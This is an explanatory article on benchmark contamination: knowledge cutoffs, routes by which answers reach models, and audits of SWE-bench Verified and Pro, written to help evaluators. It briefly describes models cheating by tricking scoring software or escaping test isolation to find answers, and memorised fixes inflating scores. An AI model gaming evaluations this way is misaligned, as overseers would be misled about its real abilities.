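# Benchmarks Released After a Model Was Trained: Contamination, Timing and Incentives

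## Why a later release date seems to protect a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. A model may therefore have trained on the same questions later used to test it, in which case its score overstates its ability. A common remedy is to use a benchmark released after the model was trained, since the training data cannot contain questions that nobody had written yet. This remedy works under certain conditions, few of which can be confirmed from the release date alone.

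### Scores, training and cutoffs

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community shares as a framework for comparing models. The dataset pairs each input with a desired output, and the metric turns the model's outputs into a number. On a benchmark of 500 items with one right answer each, a score of 62% means 310 right answers. Most readers want to know how the model will do on other questions of the same kind, and the score is a guide to that only if the model reached its answers through the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

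Machine learning has long protected this inference by splitting data into a training set and a test set. As Moritz Hardt describes it in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, developers can do as they like with the training set, and their models are ranked on the test set. Hardt points out that models now train on huge crawls of the web, so evaluators neither know nor control what a model has seen. Testing a model on a benchmark released after its training is an attempt to separate training data from test data by date.

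Whether a later release date protects a benchmark depends on how the model is trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed a model massive amounts of varied data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by training it further on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Developers typically alternate post-training with tests until the results satisfy them, and many keep fine-tuning a model after its release. Whoever runs the model on a benchmark must also choose a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and computing budget used to run it.

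A knowledge cutoff is the date a developer gives for the latest material in a model's training data. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) notes that the term has no public definition and that most people take it to mean the last day of pretraining data collection. Because pretraining is expensive, developers often build several released models on one pretrained model. Post-training can continue with newer data long after the stated cutoff.

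A hypothetical model, M, and benchmark, B, help to distinguish the dates. M has a stated cutoff of January 2026. Its developer finished post-training in June 2026 and released M in July. B has 500 items, and its makers published it in April 2026. M scores 62% on B.

B appeared three months after M's cutoff but two months before M's training ended. In the strict sense, a benchmark is newer only if it came out after the model under test had finished training, so B does not qualify, although a reader who compared it only with the cutoff would think it did. B would be newer for a model that finished training in March. Because each model has its own cutoff, *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting events, filters its questions separately for each model and can drop a question for one model while keeping it for another. A benchmark that is newer for one model will not be newer for models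 trained after its release.

### Contamination, overfitting and broken tests

Contamination means that information about the answers reaches a model by a route other than the ability under test. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, start from a narrower formula, in which contamination occurs when the training set and the test set overlap:

D_train ∩ D_test ≠ ∅

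Read literally, the formula does not cover paraphrased test items, because their text is different and the overlap stays empty. It also does not cover answers that a model looks up during the test, because those never enter the training set. Cheng and colleagues then broaden the definition, and the broader version is the useful one for judging a score.

A leak can be small and still matter. Suppose that M would answer a share *a* of B's items correctly without any leak, that the answers to a share *c* of the items leaked, and that M gets every leaked item right. If the leaked items are no easier than the others, the score is

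s = a + c(1 − a)

If M's true accuracy is 55%, a score of 62% requires a leaked fraction of c = 0.07 / 0.45, or about 16%. That is about 78 of 500 items. M would have answered about 43 of those correctly anyway, so the other 35 account for the full 7-point difference.

Developers can overfit to a benchmark even if no test data leaks. This happens when they tune their choices to one benchmark and raise its score more than the ability it is meant to measure. If M's developer tried ten prompts on B and kept the one with the highest score, some of the 62% would reflect how well that prompt happened to suit those 500 items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish contamination from another practice, training that uses knowledge of the evaluation tasks but not the test data. They do not call such training malpractice,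 but they find that it distorts comparisons between models.

A test with errors gives wrong marks even if the model has never seen it. Huang found several errors in the official materials for the theory exam of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school students. One question asked contestants to read a point off a graph of orbital speeds in a galaxy and calculate a mass, with a tolerance of ±25%. The curve had a physically impossible shape. A contestant who chose a point too near the peak, read it accurately and applied the right formula would get an answer outside the tolerance and lose the mark. More than seven months after the exam, Huang could find no public mention of any of the errors. A late release date doesn't prevent such errors and may make them more likely, since fewer people have had time to check the answers.

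NIST, the US standards agency, says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between a task's intended purpose and its implementation. This covers both looking up an answer and tricking the scoring software. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts an exploit as contamination only if it changes the information the model has about the answer, rather than how its answer is scored. The paper separates the two because isolating the model can prevent contamination, while preventing scoring exploits requires a better scorer.

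### The argument from dates

The case for newer benchmarks has obvious appeal. Cheng and colleagues call the use of recent data intuitive. *MathArena* (2025), which tested more than 50 language models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held that year, describes such problems as "naturally uncontaminated". Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026), in *BioStudyBench*, drew 25 data-analysis tasks from biomedical papers first published between July and September 2026, after the latest stated cutoff of any model they tested. Spelled out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

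1. The items, and the sources behind them, did not exist during the training that the stated cutoff describes.
2. No training came later.
3. The model could not fetch answers during the test.
4. Nobody chose the model or the harness by looking at scores on this benchmark.

If all four conditions hold, neither leaked answers nor tuning on the benchmark contributed to the score. This conclusion doesn't follow if any of the conditions fails.

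The least visible weakness of a late release date is that the questions may come from older sources. Suppose B's makers had assembled it in April 2026 from 2019 exam papers. The questions would be seven years old, and their worked solutions would be all over the web and so, very probably, in M's pretraining data.

M's developer continued post-training until June, so copies of B's items could have entered the data over two months, which the January cutoff does not reflect. Huang faced the same problem with a real model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a stated cutoff of January 2025, the Olympiad exam took place on 21 July 2025, and Google released the model on 19 February 2026. An agent that Huang built on it achieved a perfect score in all five runs. Huang considers it "too optimistic" to assume that an exam later than the cutoff cannot have leaked, because developers may legitimately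 use later material in post-training. Huang still thinks the result is worth reporting, with caution, since the same risk applies to most of the scores that companies publish when they release a model.

Benchmark material can also turn up in post-training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two of NVIDIA's open models, describes a check of such data against 30 benchmarks. The filter removed 20,671 samples that matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the benchmarks. These samples were only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

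Facts about training can't establish the premise about fetching answers, because it concerns the test itself. A model with a search tool can find an item published yesterday. Li and colleagues switched off web search, restricted their literature tools to records dated before each model's cutoff, and blocked the papers that contained the answers. If M had web access during the test on B, it could have copied its answers from the web even if its training data included nothing later than January.

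Choosing by score is the easiest condition to forget because it involves no leak. Developers test repeatedly during post-training, and the Nemotron report mentions that the same benchmarks are used to select checkpoints, the saved versions of a model in progress. B had been public for two months when M's developer finished. If the developer had run a dozen checkpoints on B in that time and released the one with the highest score, the choice would have favoured whichever version was luckiest on B's items.

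If a premise is false, M's score is not necessarily inflated, because M may still never have trained on any of B. But the release date is no longer a reason to believe that M didn't, and the claim would need other evidence. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark built on newly published text, also concludes from the research on contamination that recent publication alone does not establish that a test set is clean.

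### Five routes for the answers

Premises of this kind identify what to check, but they do not list the ways answers can reach a model. Angulo and colleagues, who also offer a form for disclosing such risks, derive five routes by asking whether the information arrives through training or during the test and, if through training, what it is about. Arrival during the test is one route. The other four are through training, where the information can concern the item itself, the evidence used to write it, an event that later settled the answer, or the population of similar items to which it belongs. The cases in the table are invented.

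| Route | What reaches the model | How it could happen with M and B | Premise that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording | A post-training set from May 2026 includes paraphrased items from B | New items and no later training |
| Derivative | The source of the item | An item rests on a medical case report from 2024 | New sources |
| Temporal | A later event that reveals the answer | An item asks how a court will rule; the ruling comes in May, and M trains on the news | No later training |
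| Distributional | The pattern of the items | B's items follow the template of an older exam, with new names and numbers | None |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | M's search tool opens a page with B's answers | No fetching of answers |

The direct and derivative routes can be hard to tell apart, so Angulo and colleagues ask whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. A translated or reworded item counts as direct, because it could not have spread if the original had stayed secret. The case report from 2024 was public before B existed, so it counts as derivative. The acquired route covers answers that a model finds in the test environment, on the open web, or by breaking out of its isolation. This exposure is specific to a single run, so the makers of a benchmark cannot guarantee in advance that it won't happen. Choosing a model by its scores has no row in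 the table because it conveys no information about the answers.

Their central claim is that withholding the test closes only the direct route. If B's makers had kept all 500 items private, no copy could have entered M's post-training data. But the case report would still be in the pretraining data, the news of the ruling would still have arrived in May, and the old template would be just as familiar. The claim needs a slight qualification for the acquired route, because secrecy, while it lasts, does keep B's own answer file off the web. A model with a search tool could still find the case report.

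By the same reasoning, a late release date protects a benchmark about as much as secrecy does. It closes the direct route if the model isn't trained further after the release. It closes the derivative route only if the sources are as new as the items, and the temporal route only if the event that decides the answer also happened after training. Angulo and colleagues note that a model can still retrieve answers during the test even if the benchmark is newer than its cutoff, and that a date check doesn't catch new items built on an old template.

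Whether that last case counts as contamination is debatable. People also learn by training on familiar kinds of problems, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as separate from contamination. Angulo and colleagues say the answer depends on which ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. If B is presented as a test of reasoning and M's accuracy falls when someone renames the characters and changes the numbers, then the 62% partly measured familiarity, even if all four premises are true.

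Models can answer many BioStudyBench tasks correctly without using the ability being tested. Li and colleagues ran every task both with data and tools and with the question alone. Given only the question, the eight models still passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks. In a wider screen of 2,131 papers from after its cutoff, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it matched the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that were not null. Undetected exposure could explain some of this, but most of it is probably because an informed reader could guess many biomedical findings. Access to data and tools raised the pass rate by 47 percentage points on average, and that gain is better evidence of skill at data analysis than the pass rate itself.

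## Checking that the benchmark is newer than the model

An evaluator who relies on a benchmark's release date has to compare it with the date the model stopped training. Developers rarely publish that date, and the knowledge cutoff they do publish can be months earlier.

### Six dates to write down

A proper check needs six dates. The last column of the table gives them for the invented model M and benchmark B.

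| Date | Where to look | M and B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining cutoff | The developer's model page or system card | January 2026 |
| End of post-training | Seldom published; the release date is the latest it can be | June 2026 |
| Last update under the same model name | Version notes and the full model ID | None announced |
| Source of each item | The benchmark's paper and data files | Not yet checked |
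| Publication of the benchmark | The first public copy, including drafts and code repositories | April 2026 |
| Test run | The evaluator's logs | August 2026 |

(A system card is a developer's own report on a model's training and testing.)

Benchmark B counts as newer than model M only if it came out after M's post-training and any later updates. B came out after the January cutoff but two months before post-training ended, so its date alone does not show that the 62% score is free of contamination. The sources of the items need a separate row because a new question can be based on old material.

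Some rows will stay empty. The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an entry, which they think is often the truthful one for models whose weights are secret. An evaluator who cannot learn when post-training ended can use the release date instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes that date as a strict upper bound on the cutoff, because nearly all providers leave a version's weights unchanged after release. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a hard limit for models that anyone can download, but as less reliable for models that run only on the vendor's servers. If M's developer had not disclosed the June date, the evaluator would have used the July release date, and B would have failed by three months.

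### What developers disclose

Anthropic publishes two cutoffs for its Claude models. Its *Choosing a model* page defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" as the broader date range of the data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025 and the training data cutoff was July 2025. A benchmark from April 2025 would be newer than the first date but older than the second, so the later date is the one to use. For Claude Fable 5, both cutoffs are January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, but Anthropic released the model on 9 June, more than four months later.

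The end of post-training is harder to find. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives September 2026 as the release date of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and mentions "substantial post-training", but it gives no end date in its description of the training. Other developers have published less. Paleka and colleagues note that Mistral, a French developer, gives no explicit cutoff for its models. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*) could not find a cutoff for Google's code-bison, so they assumed February 2023, the cutoff of two sibling models released within weeks of it. That was a sensible guess, but the timeline should label it as a guess.

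Cutoffs copied from papers can also be wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists "early 2025" as the stated cutoff of both Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's own list, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives January 2026 for Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6. The paper's forecasting questions closed from September 2026 onwards, so they still came after both cutoffs, but by about seven months for Opus and twelve for Sonnet instead of the twenty that the paper reports. A benchmark from the summer of 2025 would have passed the check with the paper's cutoff but failed it with Anthropic's.

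### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

Developers state a training cutoff to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers did not design it to separate training data from test data. The cutoff may cover only pretraining, while the user preference data collected afterwards contains small amounts of newer information. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) calls this stage mid-training and gives code, medical databases and internal company documents as examples of what it adds. Readers cannot tell from a single date which of these stages it covers.

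OpenAI's GPT-4o may be an example of such a leak. The August 2024 version has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and when Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they wrote in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials did not announce until 8 November. They do not treat this as proof, since newspapers were discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

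Web crawls cause an error in the other direction, because a new crawl contains a lot of old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a resource that a model's knowledge matches best. They collected versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured a model's average perplexity (how badly it predicts a text) on each month's versions. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

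For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, this method recovered the true date of March 2020. For RedPajama, a model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, it gave mid-2019. Cheng, Marone and colleagues searched the training data and found that the estimate was early because more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles there were versions from before 2023, mostly from web crawls. The developers' software for removing duplicates had missed many copies, including pairs that differed only in spacing. Even FalconRW, whose makers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, contained Wikipedia text from other sites.

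A benchmark published after a model's effective cutoff may still have been in its training data. RedPajama's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is before 2021, but the model was trained on web crawls up to 2023, which could have included a benchmark published in 2021. The effective cutoff reflects the date of most of what a model learned from one resource, but a single page may be enough for contamination.

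### Estimating the cutoff from a model's answers

The perplexity method is still used, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied it to five more models. But it requires the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text, which evaluators usually cannot get from closed models. In more recent work, researchers instead ask models about dated facts and look for the point where the answers get worse.

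Pęzik and colleagues tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. A language model drew about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept those whose answers they judged hard to predict. The same language model scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched the scores for abrupt drops. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used 2,226 financial facts from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation rates, share prices and decisions of the US Federal Reserve. They set aside the 47% of numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They date the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance, about 27%.

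| Model | Stated cutoff | Where accuracy drops | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Financial facts |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | Financial facts |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | October 2023 | News events |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | News events |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | News events |
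| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | News events |

The two estimates for Llama 3.3 are more than two years apart. The model evidently retained news from much later dates than exact prices and rates, so each estimate applies only to the kind of fact used to make it. Qian and colleagues recommend testing forecasts only on periods after the measured end of a model's knowledge. This is risky when the measured end is earlier than the stated cutoff. By their estimate, an evaluator could test Llama 3.3 on events from 2022, even though the model would have retained news of many of them.

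Claude Sonnet 4's average score drops twice. It was 1.25 out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited set of later material, though this is only a guess from the curve. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. The model declined 46.8% of the questions in the middle period, and a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events can score low even on events covered in its training data.

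There is good evidence that a model's stated cutoff often marks a real break in its knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasts on questions from before and after each model's cutoff, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better). GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 at September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at January 2025. If the later questions had been harder, both models would have got worse at the same time. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, while the models' average rose from 0.11 to 0.24.

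Asking the model for its cutoff is the least reliable method. Grok-4 answered November 2023, a year before the date its developer gives, and GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, nearly three years before its developer's date. Models are also inaccurate when reporting whether they know a single fact. Qian and colleagues let GPT-5 state with each answer whether it knew the value or was guessing. It chose "I know" for 38% of the facts, but it was still right on 61% of those it said it was guessing. Telling it to answer as if on a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

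Behavioural tests can therefore show that a stated cutoff is too early, but they cannot show that a benchmark was absent from the training data. If M could answer unpredictable questions about events in April 2026, its evaluator would know that the January cutoff was too early. But even if M's knowledge of the news stopped in January, B's items could still be in its post-training data, since a developer can add thousands of practice questions without adding any news. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but they add that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so the buffer may amount to waiting for the release. Using the release date is simpler, but it rules out some benchmarks that the model never saw.

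### Hosted models and submitted items

Many models run only on their developer's servers, where the same name can refer to different versions over time. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and a new version gets a new ID. For earlier models it also offers short aliases that point to the most recent dated version, so scores recorded under the same alias in different months may come from different models. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 system card that it continually updates its models, and that its comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Qian and colleagues dropped one model from their study because they could not verify which version they were reaching. Evaluators should record the full model ID and the date of the run.

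The system prompt can also change while the weights stay the same. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for Anthropic's chat service mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model behind it had a cutoff of November 2024. A model tested through a chat service can therefore have information newer than its training data.

Testing a hosted model also means sending it the questions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the company requires 30 days of data retention for its Fable models, for safety monitoring. When Anthropic introduced this policy with Fable 5, it said it would not train on the retained traffic and would delete it after 30 days in nearly all cases, Samaa TV reported. TechSpot later reported that further changes to retention would begin in the fall of 2026, so the terms to record are those in force on the day of the run.

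Retained items are not necessarily used for training, and for a public benchmark like B, retention adds little risk because the items are already on the web. The risk is greater for items that their makers want to keep secret. Anthropic says that the training mix for Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, and data that users have explicitly permitted it to use. OpenAI lists information from users among the training sources for GPT-5.6. An evaluator who reports a badly answered item as a bug could therefore be supplying it for training. Trial runs carry a similar risk. If B's makers had tried out draft items on an earlier model from M's developer in February, copies would have reached the developer's servers two months before publication, and the timeline should start in February.

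### Newer for one model, older for the next

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that lost its protection against contamination before its makers had finished writing it up. The research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a post-training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had published in January 2026. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. According to Epoch AI, neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

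Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain over the starting method. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and counting only the parts of the method that were within the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

In the meantime OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose newer training data probably included the paper. Both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though its write-up never mentioned SDPO. Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model fully solved the task, so knowing the method was not enough. But comparing Astra's score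 with Sol's would not be a fair measure of inventiveness, because Sol had to look for the answer that Astra remembered.

The experiment also shows the limits of dates given only by month. The SDPO paper appeared in the same month as Fable 5's stated cutoff and more than four months before the model's release, so the dates could not establish that Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Fable 5's failure is only weak evidence that it hadn't, because Fable 5.1 knew the method and still could not make it work.

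Unless its makers keep adding new items, B will also eventually be older than every model then in use, and all of those models will fail the check. For example, if M's developer begins training a successor in September 2026 on data collected up to August, B's items can enter the data without anyone doing anything improper.

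## Checking whether new questions reuse old material

The timeline for benchmark B still had an empty row for the source of each item. The source matters because a new item can be based on old material that the model trained on. Suppose the evaluator fills in the row and finds that 400 of the 500 items derive from material older than January 2026, model M's stated cutoff. Some of these items ask the model to fix a bug that the program's maintainers fixed in 2023. Others ask for a finding from a 2024 paper or reword a problem from an old competition.

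A model that finished training in March, before B came out, would pass the check on dates, but it could still have trained on the old texts behind those 400 items.

Each item should be dated by the earliest public text that reveals its answer. For a bug, that is the day the fix became public. For a scientific result, it is usually the date of the first preprint rather than the journal article. Competition problems are harder to date because they often have no identifiable source. Someone may independently invent a problem years after a very similar one was posted on a forum.

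### Earlier versions of AIME problems

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a US competition with 30 problems a year. *MathArena* included the February 2025 edition. One reason it gives for trusting new competitions is that their organisers vet problems for originality. The researchers used Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool, to look for earlier versions of the problems. They found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and for 1 of the 30 from HMMT, a university-run tournament. Most matches were on question-and-answer sites.

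Some matches are closer than others. Problem 1 is to find the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b* these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, and a page on Quora has the question of which bases make 9*b* + 7 divisible by *b* + 7. Since 9(*b* + 7) − (9*b* + 7) = 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56. That leaves *b* = 21 and *b* = 49, so the answer is 70. A model that had learned a worked solution to the Quora question would only need to pick out the two bases and add them. The match for problem 17 is another divisibility question with different expressions, so a model could learn the method from it but not the answer.

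In the worst case, if a model solved all eight problems only because of these pages, its score would rise by 27 percentage points. The real effect is probably far smaller, because most of the eight are among the easier problems, which a capable model can solve without help. The researchers concluded that the overall results were unaffected.

Researchers still cite the exam's date as evidence against contamination. *SOD* (2026), a paper on training small models as agents, describes the AIME problems as unlikely to be in the pretraining data of models with earlier cutoffs. That is reasonable for the exam paper itself, but the forum pages were online before the exam. A web search can't rule out reuse either, because it can miss earlier versions.

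### Questions that were open until recently

We can be more confident that an answer is new if nobody could have answered the question before. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes ArXivMath, a set of questions that the MathArena team draws every month from new mathematics preprints. A result in a new paper can still follow from earlier work. At first, a language model wrote the questions from the papers' abstracts, and automated checks tested whether earlier work already implied the answers.

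In August 2026 the team changed the procedure to favour open questions and conjectures that a recent paper had resolved. GPT-6 Astra now reads the abstracts and rejects about 95% of the papers. From each remaining paper it extracts a question that the paper answers, or drops the paper if it finds none. Another automated pass checks that the question is new and doesn't hint at its answer, and a person then reviews it. An edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work.

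In the August edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that resolved an open problem, so earlier literature had described the answer as unknown. This is much better evidence of novelty than a date. The claim that the other 32 are new depends on the judgement of GPT-6 Astra and the reviewer.

### How SWE-bench turns old fixes into new items

In benchmarks built from the history of software projects, the answers are always older than the items. The best known is SWE-bench, released in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each item starts with an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) from one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The benchmark's makers used only issues that had already been resolved, and paired each with the pull request (a proposed change to the code, usually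 with tests) that resolved it.

The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, but never the tests, and has to write its own fix. It passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and those that used to succeed still do.

Building benchmark tasks from issues in software projects makes the tasks realistic, and the projects already supply the tests. But an issue qualifies only after someone has fixed it in public, so the fix is already on the web when the benchmark is built, often along with a discussion and a line in the release notes. A new benchmark of this kind avoids contamination only if the fixes themselves, not just the benchmark, were published after the model was trained.

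The original SWE-bench also contained unclear tasks and unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers per problem, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on Verified slowed in late 2025 and early 2026, when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

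In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that the task description didn't include. One task for the code checker pylint was to improve its diagrams, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution would fail if it used another name. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't part of the task. For example, the description of one task from the mathematics library SymPy covered one bug, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three. The other 7 tasks had different flaws.

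The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge could pass none of them, it could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. This ceiling is approximate because OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model might pass a few by luck. Some of the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may also be flawed.

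GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its benchmark score. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a new `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that such a parameter was added "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's release notes list it under version 4.1.

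GPT-5.2 could have learned this from the release notes alone, so deleting every copy of SWE-bench from its training data would not have removed the information. But OpenAI gives the model's reasoning for only this one of the 31 tasks, so some of the others may have been good guesses.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, original fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it tried to get the tested model to produce details that GPT-5 had not supplied. It could change the system prompt, the question and the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had emerged. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

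All three models reproduced details of some tasks. After a hint about missing usernames, GPT-5.2 wrote out a fix from Django, including a condition about missing passwords that the hint did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned details of the issue, the corrected code and the line numbers.

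This is strong evidence that the models had trained on the fixes, but not that they had trained on SWE-bench itself. The comment that Claude reproduced comes from Astropy's own code, and a SWE-bench ID contains the pull request number, so material from GitHub could account for everything the models reproduced. OpenAI also says that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data. It doesn't report how much more likely, or how many tasks showed strong evidence of contamination, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown.

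### The move to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended that other developers do the same and use SWE-Bench Pro. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe this benchmark, which they designed at the company Scale AI to be harder and to resist contamination. Its reference solutions average 107 lines of code across about four files. It also takes its tasks from past changes to a project's code, by comparing the consecutive versions before and after each change. Engineers then add a fuller description and a list of requirements.

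The benchmark's protection comes from licences and secrecy rather than dates:

| Set | Tasks | Where the code comes from | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects with copyleft licences | Everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects with copyleft licences | The benchmark's makers |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects bought from start-ups | The benchmark's makers |

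A copyleft licence requires people who distribute a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter companies from training on such code. But web crawlers can still collect the code, and OpenAI's probe also found some contamination in Pro. The cases were rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

The held-out set has the same weakness. Nobody outside has seen its tasks, but they come from public projects, so a model could have trained on the fixes. This set can show whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks, but only the commercial set also uses private sources.

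Scores on the commercial set were much lower. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code. Memorizing the public projects would also raise scores on the public tasks, and the scores alone can't separate the two causes.

Developers soon attached warnings to their own results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-bench Pro score with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 included a footnote that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. Ganhotra complains that the labs know enough to footnote these numbers but go on reporting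 them. Readers can't correct a score using a footnote that only mentions memorisation. Ganhotra's proposal that developers publish a second score for any cleaner part of a benchmark is more useful.

### The broken tasks that a model passed

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July 2026, five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

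An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%).

Most of the flaws cause correct work to fail. The tests are too strict, or the description omits something the tests require, or it points in the wrong direction. A model should rarely pass such tasks, so a score of 80.3% is surprisingly high. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed some broken ones:

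broken and passed ≥ 80.3% + 34.1% − 100% = 14.4%

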